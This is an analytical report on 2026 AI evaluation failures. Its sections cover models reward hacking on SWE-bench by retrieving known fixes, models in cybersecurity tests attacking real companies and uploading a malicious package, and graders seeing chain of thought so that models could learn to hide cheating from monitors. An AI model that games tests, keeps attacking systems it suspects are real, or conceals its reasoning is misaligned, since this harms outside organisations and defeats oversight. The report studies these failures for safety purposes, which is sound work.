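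September is the better date for the warning, because the July post described only a possibility and played it down. In November NIST mentioned the flaw in an account of cheating on AI evaluations, which it had also found in its own tests of agents. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or should have known better. It is concerned with whether a score measures what the evaluator wanted to measure. It adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair, because they penalise models that keep to the spirit of the instructions.

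### Developers that repaired their training tasks

The Chinese company Xiaomi acted on the warning within about four months. According to its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (January 2026), it switched to the repaired version of SWE-bench and applied the same repair to its own training tasks. Xiaomi also trained one of Alibaba's models, Qwen3-32B, on unrepaired tasks and counted commands typical of searching the history. That model tended to earn its rewards by looking at later fixes. Xiaomi checked its own model repeatedly and found no reward hacking.

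The Qwen Team also started with the standard repair, but it proved too weak. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (February 2026), late in reinforcement learning, agents that could no longer find the fix in the local history tried to reconnect the project to GitHub or download a fresh copy. The team kept internet access because agents need it to install software and read documentation, but it blocked any command that contained both a link to a code project and a word associated with downloading, and told the agent why.

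The report plots training with and without this blocker. With the blocker, the agent's average attempt grew from 50 to 130 steps, which the team took as a sign that the model was learning to handle longer problems. In the other run, the agent learned to retrieve answers as it became more capable, so a higher score there is poor evidence of better programming.

After reading transcripts, the team concluded that its blocker had effectively eliminated the behaviour. That may have been too optimistic, because a rule that matches particular words misses any route the team did not foresee. In June 2026, *The Verification Horizon* still listed searching the history among the shortcuts to watch for.

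Other teams seem to have discovered the problem for themselves. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), published in August, describes agents that found fixes in the history or downloaded them during training. The team then hid the history. *Maco-RL*, from November, reports the same behaviour in training and on SWE-bench Verified. If those runs took place in 2026, both teams ran into a problem that already had a published solution, though both then dealt with it.

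IQuestLab has less of an excuse for its inflated score, because it used old copies of the SWE-bench Verified tasks instead of downloading the ones the maintainers had repaired months earlier. It first announced a score of 81.4% for its IQuest-Coder-V1, then corrected it to 76.2%, according to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*.

### The same flaw in SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data and tests, released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025 as a harder successor with 731 public tasks. It had the same flaw. Kahn's report appeared that month, so Scale AI had little or no time to use it before the release. But one user reported the leak on SWE-Bench Pro's page before the end of 2025, and another reported it in 2026.

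SWE-Bench Pro became more important in February 2026, when OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and recommended Pro instead until better tests were ready. When the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, began using SWE-Bench Pro, it found agents exploiting both the history and the internet. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains how CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub in its own copy, and warns that the official copies in Harbor, a widely used testing system, might still have the flaw.

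In May Datacurve, which makes a competing test, found that SWE-Bench Pro still came with the full code history. VentureBeat reported that Datacurve judged more than 12% of the runs it reviewed from both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to be cheating, while most other models didn't use the history to cheat. According to AI Engineer's summary of a later Datacurve talk, Opus 4.6 tried to recover the fix from the history in 25% of runs, Opus 4.7 in 18%, Google's Gemini models in about 1% and OpenAI's GPT models in none. The summary doesn't give the number of runs behind these figures. Even so, the gap suggests that the shared test gave every model the opportunity but doesn't explain why some took it far more often.

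### Cursor's audit

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) reports an audit by the coding company Cursor. An AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, without knowing which had passed. It judged that Opus had retrieved a known fix in 63% of the successful attempts. Opus found the fix on the public web in 57% of all attempts and in the project's history in 9%.

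Cursor then removed the history and restricted internet access to a list of sites that supply software packages. It ran the models again on SWE-Bench Pro and on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version that covers more programming languages.

| Model | Test | Usual conditions | History and internet restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
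| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Max | Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Composer is Cursor's own model, so Cursor competes with the companies whose models it audited. But the audit's results on SWE-Bench Pro were unfavorable to Cursor, since Composer had the largest drop. On Multilingual, Composer ranked above GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 under the usual conditions but below both under the restricted ones, which is the unfairness NIST had warned about.

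The 63% figure overstates how much Opus depended on copying. Under the usual conditions, Opus passed about 637 of the 731 tasks. It retrieved the fix in about 401 of those and solved the other 236 or so by itself. Under the restrictions, it passed about 534. If these included all the tasks it had solved by itself and none it had failed before, it solved nearly 300 of the 401 copied tasks (about three-quarters) without the answer.

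Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that a leading model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of them. Models often seem to copy an answer because it is easier, even when they could have worked it out.

The drop in scores reflects more than cheating, because the restrictions also removed documentation and other legitimate help. That effect was probably small, since Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on each test. Jain notes that attempts to cheat became more common when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping.

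Instructions may also explain a conflicting result for the same model. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) ran nine models from six developers on 20 hard tasks, with no internet access and no later history available. Nearly every model still looked for the answer, but Claude Opus 4.8 did not. Gui concluded that recent Claude models no longer had the problem. Cursor's audit shows that this conclusion was too broad, at least when the model has internet access and the prompt urges it on.

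### Whether a realistic task includes the internet

One objection is that none of this should count as cheating. Programmers routinely search the web, and a sensible one would look for an existing fix before spending an afternoon on a bug. An agent that does the same is arguably doing its job well.

This is a fair defence of internet access, but not of leaving later history in the project. A programmer with a new bug can read the project's past but not a fix that hasn't been written yet. Epoch AI's engineer had made this distinction in July 2025, and a tester can apply it by deleting only the history that came after the original problem.

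Whether to allow internet access is harder to decide. Jain accepts that some tests should measure how well an agent uses everything available to it, and argues that the tester has to decide what the score is meant to show. If the score is meant to show whether an agent can fix a bug that nobody has fixed before, a published fix invalidates it. Cursor prefers tests built from private projects, where an agent can use the web freely because the answers aren't online. For public projects, its restricted list is a reasonable compromise, though a newer release of a package could contain the fix.

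### Who failed to learn

The case against Scale AI is the strongest. It had a specific warning about its own test by the end of 2025, but the history was still there in May 2026. It published the repaired version in October. Deleting the history would not have been enough, since Opus 4.8 found far more fixes online, but Scale AI already had evidence of that risk from its own research. According to NIST's account, the company caught models looking up test answers on the web, and their scores fell by about 15% when it blocked one site that hosted the answers.

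A fix was available, since CAIS and Cursor each made one for their own use. Scale AI may have hesitated because changing a popular test makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. That is a real drawback, but the old scores were already unreliable, and notifying users would have taken almost no effort.

The repair in October went further than CAIS's. Dan and colleagues allowed agents to contact only the server that ran the model, and graded each solution in a fresh copy of the project. The fresh copy mattered because some agents that couldn't download a missing component made a fake one, which passed in the agent's own workspace but failed in the fresh copy. A company that had acted on the 2025 warning might not have foreseen this, so failed learning explains the problems with the history and the open internet but not the fake components.

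Those who reported scores share some of the blame. Testers could guard against leaked answers, since Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes running that test without internet access and with all later history removed. Cursor admits that its copies of SWE-bench's tasks predated the 2025 repair. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro after a user had publicly reported the leak. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gave a different reason, that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and nobody has established how much of the rise came from copied answers.

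The shared test is enough to explain why the same failure appeared in the developers' scores, but not why models keep searching when there is nothing to find. Gui thinks they learned the habit from training tasks that leaked their answers, and Xiaomi's experiment with Qwen3-32B supports this. If so, a developer that went on using unrepaired training tasks after September 2025 failed to learn. But Xiaomi had repaired its tasks by January 2026, and its later MiMo-V2.6 Flash still searched for answers in Gui's tests. Some of Xiaomi's other training tasks may have leaked answers, or agents may search everywhere when they are stuck, which would fit Gui's finding that most of the attempts were on the hardest problems. Training two copies of one model, one on leaky tasks and the other on sealed versions of the same tasks, would help to separate these explanations.

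## One testing company's error and break-ins by four developers' models, 2026

An error in another shared test did more damage than the leaked answers in SWE-bench, which mainly distorted scores. In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computer systems while taking security tests run by one company, Irregular.

The company Irregular tests how well developers' models can hack before the models are released. As in AISI's flag-finding tasks, a model has to find hidden information in a simulated network. The aim is to learn how much the model could help a criminal, so the filters that normally block hacking requests are turned off. This is safe only if the model can't reach real machines.

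### Open internet access and a matching name

The test machines could reach the internet, although the models' instructions said otherwise. In at least one test, the fictional target company had the same name as a real web domain.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how the test's fictional target came to share a name with a real website. In the test scenario, a malicious employee of a medium-sized company wants sensitive data from its database. Irregular's engineers normally check that a fictional name doesn't belong to an existing company or website, but this domain was not widely known and they missed it. The model received the target's name and its addresses inside the simulation. It stayed inside the simulation in nearly all runs, but in a handful it attacked the real site, which lacked several common protections and was easy to break into.

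The open internet connection was a more important error than the matching name, which would have been harmless if the connection had been closed. Even with a different name, a model could still have used the open connection to find other real systems, as some did.

It is less clear who was responsible for the connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Sabin (2026), in *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing*, cites a source who said Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures for tests that typically had internet access. Irregular says the access was unintentional in these cases, but that some tests need internet access to be realistic because real attackers use the internet.

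Nobody noticed the break-ins for months. According to Irregular, they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular often has only 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of runs, and the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity even when nothing has gone wrong. A real attack is therefore hard to pick out by how malicious it looks. But in a test that is supposed to be closed, any connection to an outside address is a sign of trouble, and software can search for such connections.

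### When the break-ins happened

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into real systems, which Anthropic discovers only in August |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July |
| May | Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a separate incident involving Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins searching its test records and stops its cybersecurity tests |
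| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| 4 August | OpenAI discloses its Irregular incident |
| 5 August | Meta confirms one |
| 18 September | Google confirms three break-ins |

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Irregular was not involved, but the incident was the first prominent warning that summer that a model might attack outsiders during a test.

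No incident involving Irregular is known to have happened after that warning, but several have no public date. OpenAI and Meta have not said when their runs took place, and Anthropic has not dated all of its own. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, places all the incidents in May, but Anthropic's began earlier.

Any run after the warning must have fallen within nine days at most, because Anthropic stopped its tests on 23 July and Irregular says it had resolved the problem before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July. To act on the warning in that time, a developer would have had to infer from an escape at OpenAI that its own supplier had left a connection open. Nobody had found that fault until Anthropic's search, and Irregular learned of it only on 27 July.

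Failed learning therefore doesn't explain these break-ins. Turning off internet access would have been an easy fix, but no warning had reached the developers. The record of the January run could have provided one if somebody had read it at the time.

The developers can still be faulted for not checking. Anthropic lists several precautions that might have prevented its incidents, including testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during each run. None of these required a warning from a competitor. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had spent the spring strengthening its own security but overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

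### Four announcements about one supplier

The public learned about the break-ins over 50 days, one developer at a time. When Meta confirmed its case, Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) described it as the latest after similar incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. The Hugging Face incident and another at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which were in fact separate, became public in the same few weeks. Together, these reports made it easy to conclude that developers everywhere were losing control of their models.

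Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's, but two days later it would not say whether the problem had affected any other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google had known about its Gemini model's break-ins since the end of July (The Irish Times, 2026, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*). Irregular says it timed its own account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but the account was online by mid-August, a month before Google confirmed anything.

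In September Irregular confirmed that all four developers' incidents had the same origin, a badly configured test environment. Constantin points out that we therefore learn more from them about how developers manage a supplier than about what models can now do. If four developers had independently lost control of their models, we would have learned something about the models' capabilities.

When four developers report similar accidents within weeks, a shared cause is the first thing to look for, because independent errors would rarely coincide. Here the coupling factor was Irregular's environment, through which one error affected several developers.

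Sharing a supplier also made the fault easier to remove. Once Irregular knew about the fault, it could close the connection for every client at once, without waiting for each developer to find the problem.

#### One scenario or three

Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, the one with the matching name. Anthropic describes three scenarios, one for each incident it reported in July.

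Only one of those three involved the matching name. In it, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company and attacked the real company instead. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In the third, an internal research model that couldn't reach its target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application.

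The two accounts are compatible if Irregular is describing only the incident that several of its clients shared. OpenAI (2026) says its model also attacked a site whose domain matched the fictional target's name, and Sabin reports a matching name in Google's case. But a single matching name can't explain the PyPI upload or the 9,000 scans. All of Anthropic's incidents involved the same supplier and an open connection. Anthropic now believes none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

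Better checks on fictional names would have protected the company with the matching domain, but not the organisations that Mythos 5 and the research model attacked. Irregular recommends rechecking the names before each run, since someone can register a new domain at any time, but it attributes most of the issues it found to internet access.

### How the models behaved on real systems

The models could reach real organisations because they had open internet access, but that doesn't explain why some kept attacking after they had reason to think their targets were real.

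| Model | Behaviour when the target appeared to be real |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Considered that the internet might be real, decided it was simulated, and continued |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |
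| Google's Gemini | Stopped in all three cases, according to Google |
| OpenAI's model | Mistook the site for part of the test; OpenAI does not say whether it ever recognised the error |
| Meta's model | Not disclosed |

Opus 4.7's attack had the most serious effects of the three that Anthropic reported in July. The model took passwords and other credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In two of the four runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

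Mythos 5 went to greater lengths, at one point trying to find money for a phone number so that it could register the email address it needed to open a PyPI account. Early in the run, it noted that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that everything was simulated, partly because the system's calendar said 2026. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

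Less is known about Meta's case. The Information reported, according to Reuters, that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the internal environment of the company it entered. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective after finishing its investigation.

Irregular argues that the episode shows nothing notable about any particular model, because most leading models could have broken into such a poorly protected site. That is a good point about hacking ability, but a model that can break into a site can still stop once it knows the site is real.

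Still, the table is a poor basis for ranking developers. The models had different tasks, and most rows each describe a single run. Anthropic also searched thoroughly for incidents and published far more detail than the other developers, so its longer list does not show that Claude behaves worse than other models.

### From operational failure to misalignment

In July Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its prompt had told Claude there was no internet access, so Claude could reasonably have taken real systems for simulated ones, since realistic details are common in such tests. Anthropic was also encouraged that its newest model had stopped on its own.

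By 31 August Anthropic was describing an operational failure and two problems with the models' behaviour. In September it judged that behaviour misaligned. Anthropic calls one problem *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other is *recklessness*, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. The company also withdrew its earlier claims about what Claude had believed, because it had relied too heavily on the model's chain of thought.

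The change followed experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original records and altered the evidence they saw. When Mythos 5 saw clearer signs that the internet was real, it acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but it attacked about as much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the run, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the attack.

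Authorisation made more difference to Opus 4.7's behaviour. The model had assumed that the real company was a permitted target, and it went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. This fits the misunderstanding Anthropic described in July better than Mythos 5's behaviour does, but Opus 4.7 had almost never questioned its assumption during the original runs.

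The experiments also weakened the encouraging result from July. When Anthropic reran the research model from points in its record, the model continued the attack in most cases, so it may have stopped in the original run by luck.

In a simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did better, but still took one in about 30% of attempts. They did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

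#### Whether training contributed

Reinforcement learning is again a possible common cause of the conduct. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments that earlier models had exploited or its reviewers had found exploitable. According to Anthropic, the resulting model tended to break out of simulated test environments and attack simulated companies. None of the released models Anthropic tested behaved as badly in the same simulations.

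The experiment shows that a lot of reward hacking in training can produce this kind of behaviour, but it does not show that this happened in Mythos 5. Anthropic later searched its training records for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Examples of it occurred during reinforcement learning but did not become more frequent as training went on. The common cause of the exposure is well established, but a common cause for the models' conduct remains a hypothesis without similar studies of the OpenAI, Meta and Google models.

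#### Google's view

Google judged Gemini's behaviour differently. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, as saying that "the model acted appropriately". Google described the episode as mistaken identity rather than misalignment, and for that reason had not disclosed it before the Wall Street Journal approached the company.

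Sabin reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials found in a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it identified the companies as real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that it reportedly took no information from their systems. By this account, Gemini behaved much better than Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5.

But calling Gemini's conduct appropriate goes too far, because it stopped only after getting in. A careful human tester would have checked who owned a system before trying to enter it. Three stops are encouraging, but Anthropic's research model also stopped and then usually carried on when Anthropic repeated the situation. Google could test Gemini in the same way.

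Google's reason for staying silent is also weak, because whether a model was misaligned doesn't determine whether outsiders should know about a break-in. The delay probably put other developers at little extra risk, since Irregular had already told the relevant ones and closed the connection. But it kept outside researchers from comparing models, because for seven weeks they lacked the best available example of a model that stopped.

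### How one disclosure uncovered the others

The break-ins ended because Anthropic learned from OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, although failed learning had not caused them. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 runs for any in which Claude, like OpenAI's models, had reached the internet from a test that should have been closed. The search began two days after the disclosure and found the three incidents the next day.

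Anthropic then told Irregular, which told OpenAI two days later. OpenAI's disclosure of one incident thus led it to learn of another eight days later. Without that disclosure, the break-ins might have gone unnoticed for much longer, because they had not been detected by Irregular, Anthropic or the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached first.

Anthropic acted on the warning from its competitor OpenAI, although the two companies' incidents had different causes. OpenAI's models had defeated a barrier, whereas Anthropic's had encountered none. Anthropic could hardly have known this when it started searching, because it didn't yet know that it had a problem.

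Anthropic's first AI-assisted search was fast, but it missed a set of records with internet access, including the January run, so its results put the start of the problem three months too late. The company found the missing records in August while preparing material for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, of which 9.2 million showed possible signs of internet access. Anthropic reports that a closer review by Claude found no further cases of similar severity.

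Anthropic also changed what it asks of outside testers. They should run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default and verify this before each test. They should also confirm that the task has a solution. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, whereas the old ones only told it that it had no access. A model can follow the new instruction even if someone has left a connection open. A monitor given the permitted scope should stop any run that goes outside it.

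These rules should prevent a repeat of the Irregular incidents with Anthropic's models. OpenAI announced a review of its arrangements with testers, and Irregular is preparing a white paper on good practice. If each developer writes different rules for the same few suppliers, misunderstandings of the kind Anthropic described could become more likely.

### The UK institute's test four days after the warning

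AISI began a cybersecurity test on Saturday 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. Unlike Irregular, it had deliberately given the models internet access, so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It, too, had switched off the developers' filters.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers the 122 attempts that seven models then made. In 10 of them, agents acted against real people or organisations or otherwise went beyond the test, taking 19 unauthorised actions in total. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

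An alert on the morning of 28 July revealed the activity, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

Four days was enough time for some fixes but probably not for others. AISI is now building finer network controls into its simulated networks, which would probably have taken longer. But in an afternoon it could have postponed the test or told the agents what they were allowed to do online. By AISI's own account, the agents had no specific instruction against misusing the internet or deceiving people. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests within two days of the same news.

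Whether the warning was specific enough is more debatable. OpenAI's disclosure showed that a model trying to succeed in a test might attack an uninvolved company, and that danger is greater when the model already has internet access. Someone at AISI could still have read the disclosure and concluded that it didn't apply, because OpenAI had reported an escape from a closed environment and AISI's was open by design.

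In AISI's July study of cheating, an accidentally impossible task had already led one agent onto an outside internet service. Some prompts in the new test contained a similar mistake, which led agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. This makes its test the closest case to failed learning in the episode. A relevant warning was public, partial fixes were available, and there was just enough time to apply them. But it isn't publicly known whether the testers had considered OpenAI's disclosure before they started, and three working days is a short time to reverse an established practice.

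### What developers had to tell one another

No rule clearly required the developers to warn one another about the break-ins. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models that took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls also counts, if this substantially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The Irregular incidents don't seem to meet either condition. Even if they had, the developers would have had to report them to the state, not to competitors.

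The Frontier Model Forum's voluntary agreement was a more natural channel, because all four developers take part in it. But a supplier's open internet connection fits none of the agreement's categories. A model that attacks real companies without being asked might fit one, as a dangerous capability. There is no public evidence that anyone used the agreement in July.

In practice, the supplier, Irregular, warned the developers. That worked fairly well, since Sabin quotes Irregular as saying it had told all the relevant developers by late July. But it also left Irregular, which had an obvious interest in discretion, to decide which developers were relevant. Irregular wants clearer arrangements for sharing information between organisations, and a framework agreed in advance for sharing sensitive evidence such as records of a model's actions. OpenAI plans to set clearer procedures for notification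 in its work with testers.

US lawmakers wanted more than voluntary arrangements. In an August letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and duties to disclose what happens in tests. According to Martin, legal liability for the break-ins was unresolved.

A duty to notify could not have prevented the Irregular break-ins, because nobody knew about them until Friday 24 July, but it might have helped AISI. By that Friday, Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test. AISI began testing the same model, with open internet access, on Saturday. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday, and no public account mentions a warning to AISI before AISI's own alarm went off on Tuesday. Anthropic was still working out what had happened, and AISI might not have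 read a message sent on Friday evening until after the weekend. But a rule requiring developers to alert everyone testing the same model within a day would have given AISI a chance to stop its test early, or not to start it.

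## Graders that saw the model's reasoning during training at Anthropic and OpenAI

In April and May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed the same kind of mistake in training recent models. During reinforcement learning, some graders that scored the models' attempts could read the chain of thought, which both companies were trying to keep out of grading.

Investigators read a model's chain of thought to find out what the model was trying to do, but the chain of thought is less useful for this if training has taught the model to make its reasoning look good.

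### How grading can teach a model to hide its plans

A grader normally sees only a model's answer or actions. The model then gains nothing by hiding a plan to cheat, so it may write the plan in its reasoning. A grader that also sees the reasoning may lower the score because of that plan. The model can avoid this by not cheating or by cheating without writing the plan down, and training reinforces whichever scores well.

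In an invented example, an agent is honest in 80 of its first 100 attempts. It cheats after writing down a plan in 18 and cheats without mentioning it in 2. The grader rejects every cheat with a written plan and accepts the others, while 40% of honest attempts pass. If each round of training makes the agent's behaviour match the attempts that passed in the round before, the shares change as follows:

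| Round | Honest | Cheating with a written plan | Cheating without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| 2 | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| 3 | 86% | 0% | 14% |
| 4 | 72% | 0% | 28% |

During training, cheating first falls from 20% to 6%. By the fourth round, the agent cheats more than it did at the start, and its reasoning shows no sign of the cheating.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a similar danger in March 2025. When they trained models' reasoning to meet a standard, such as not thinking about reward hacking, performance could improve for a while, but some misbehaviour remained and a model could learn to hide its intent. They advised against strong pressure on the reasoning of the most advanced models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this advice in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

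### A principle with exceptions

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) is a position paper signed in July 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, among others. It warns that several kinds of training could reduce *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning what it is doing. One is training that grades the reasoning directly. Another is training the answers to look good, which may change the reasoning too because the same network writes both.

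The paper did not call for a ban. Its signatories did not know how much pressure was safe, and they accepted that a developer might give up a little monitorability for a much better-behaved model. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) later gave this view some support. It found that targeted training could improve monitorability, even in models where it had already declined, though it is not clear how well the gains survive further training. In such training the developer chooses what to reward, whereas a grader that sees the reasoning by accident may reward the model for leaving out what an investigator needs.

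Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and use them in decisions about training and release. They did not ask developers to check which parts of a transcript their graders could read.

### Anthropic's three incidents

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026), a technical error in a number of training environments let the code that calculates rewards read the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning attempts. In some cases, a preference model, which is an AI model that scores the quality of outputs, could read it too. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems.

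The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic gave the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview, although others have since applied it to all three models. In describing the error, Anthropic did not explain how staff found it.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, pointed out that this was not the first time and listed two other incidents in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. In one, a separate technical error exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. In the other, graders saw Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently less by accident than because Anthropic had not settled whether it wanted to prevent this.

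### OpenAI's scan of its earlier training

OpenAI disclosed its own case on 7 May, according to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post in an online business community. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI had a policy against grading models' reasoning, but some training runs included it in the material that determined rewards.

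Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says OpenAI found the error by building software to detect when a model's reasoning reached a grader, then using it to scan earlier training runs. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, though Redwood was unsure whether that meant 1.5% of all the model's reinforcement learning or only of one part. OpenAI then repaired the affected reward systems, extended the detector and asked Redwood, Apollo Research and METR to review its analysis.

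### How much damage the errors did

Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. In one experiment, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well, so it does not seem to rely on a private code, at least in mathematics. But a model that reasons in clear English can still leave out a plan to cheat.

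Results were less reassuring on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In runs with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered this a modest but notable gain in the ability to control what the reasoning reveals. The grading error may have contributed, but so may the model's much greater general ability.

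Readers of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a copy of Redwood's post on the Alignment Forum, disagreed about whether the error could have had any effect. One argued that the reasoning was irrelevant to the reward, because the reward in office work or computer use depends on whether the model finishes the task. Another replied that graders often apply general rules of conduct as well, and would mark down a stated intention to cheat. Preference models were involved, which makes the second view more plausible, at least for some of the tasks.

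OpenAI had better evidence about its own models. It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no measurable difference in their scores. A standard measure of monitorability also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on that measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on models' reasoning, and this did not change the properties it examined. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any released model had received.

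Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused. The remaining concern is about changes too rare for OpenAI's tests to detect. If a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scores, and the grader marked down only those, it would mark down 0.1% of 1.5% of all attempts, or 15 per million. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) The comparison of graders would miss an effect this small, and the monitorability measure might not change, because the rest of the reasoning would stay the same.

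Whether 15 attempts in a million could teach a model to stop mentioning such a goal depends on how many attempts there were in total. OpenAI treats the scale of its training as a trade secret, so outsiders can't settle the question. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the error suppressed signs of such a goal. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered its scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

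#### Other reasons why reasoning becomes harder to monitor

The accidents may matter less than ordinary training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Better base models can also do more without written reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect signs of monitorability, but OpenAI expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

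Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that the accidents are not the main cause. He suspects that Claude does not distinguish strongly between reasoning and answers, so training on the answers affects both. Mythos Preview may also have copied a failure from earlier models. Anthropic trained it early on with transcripts from those models, which had learned from still earlier ones. The first models in that chain had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

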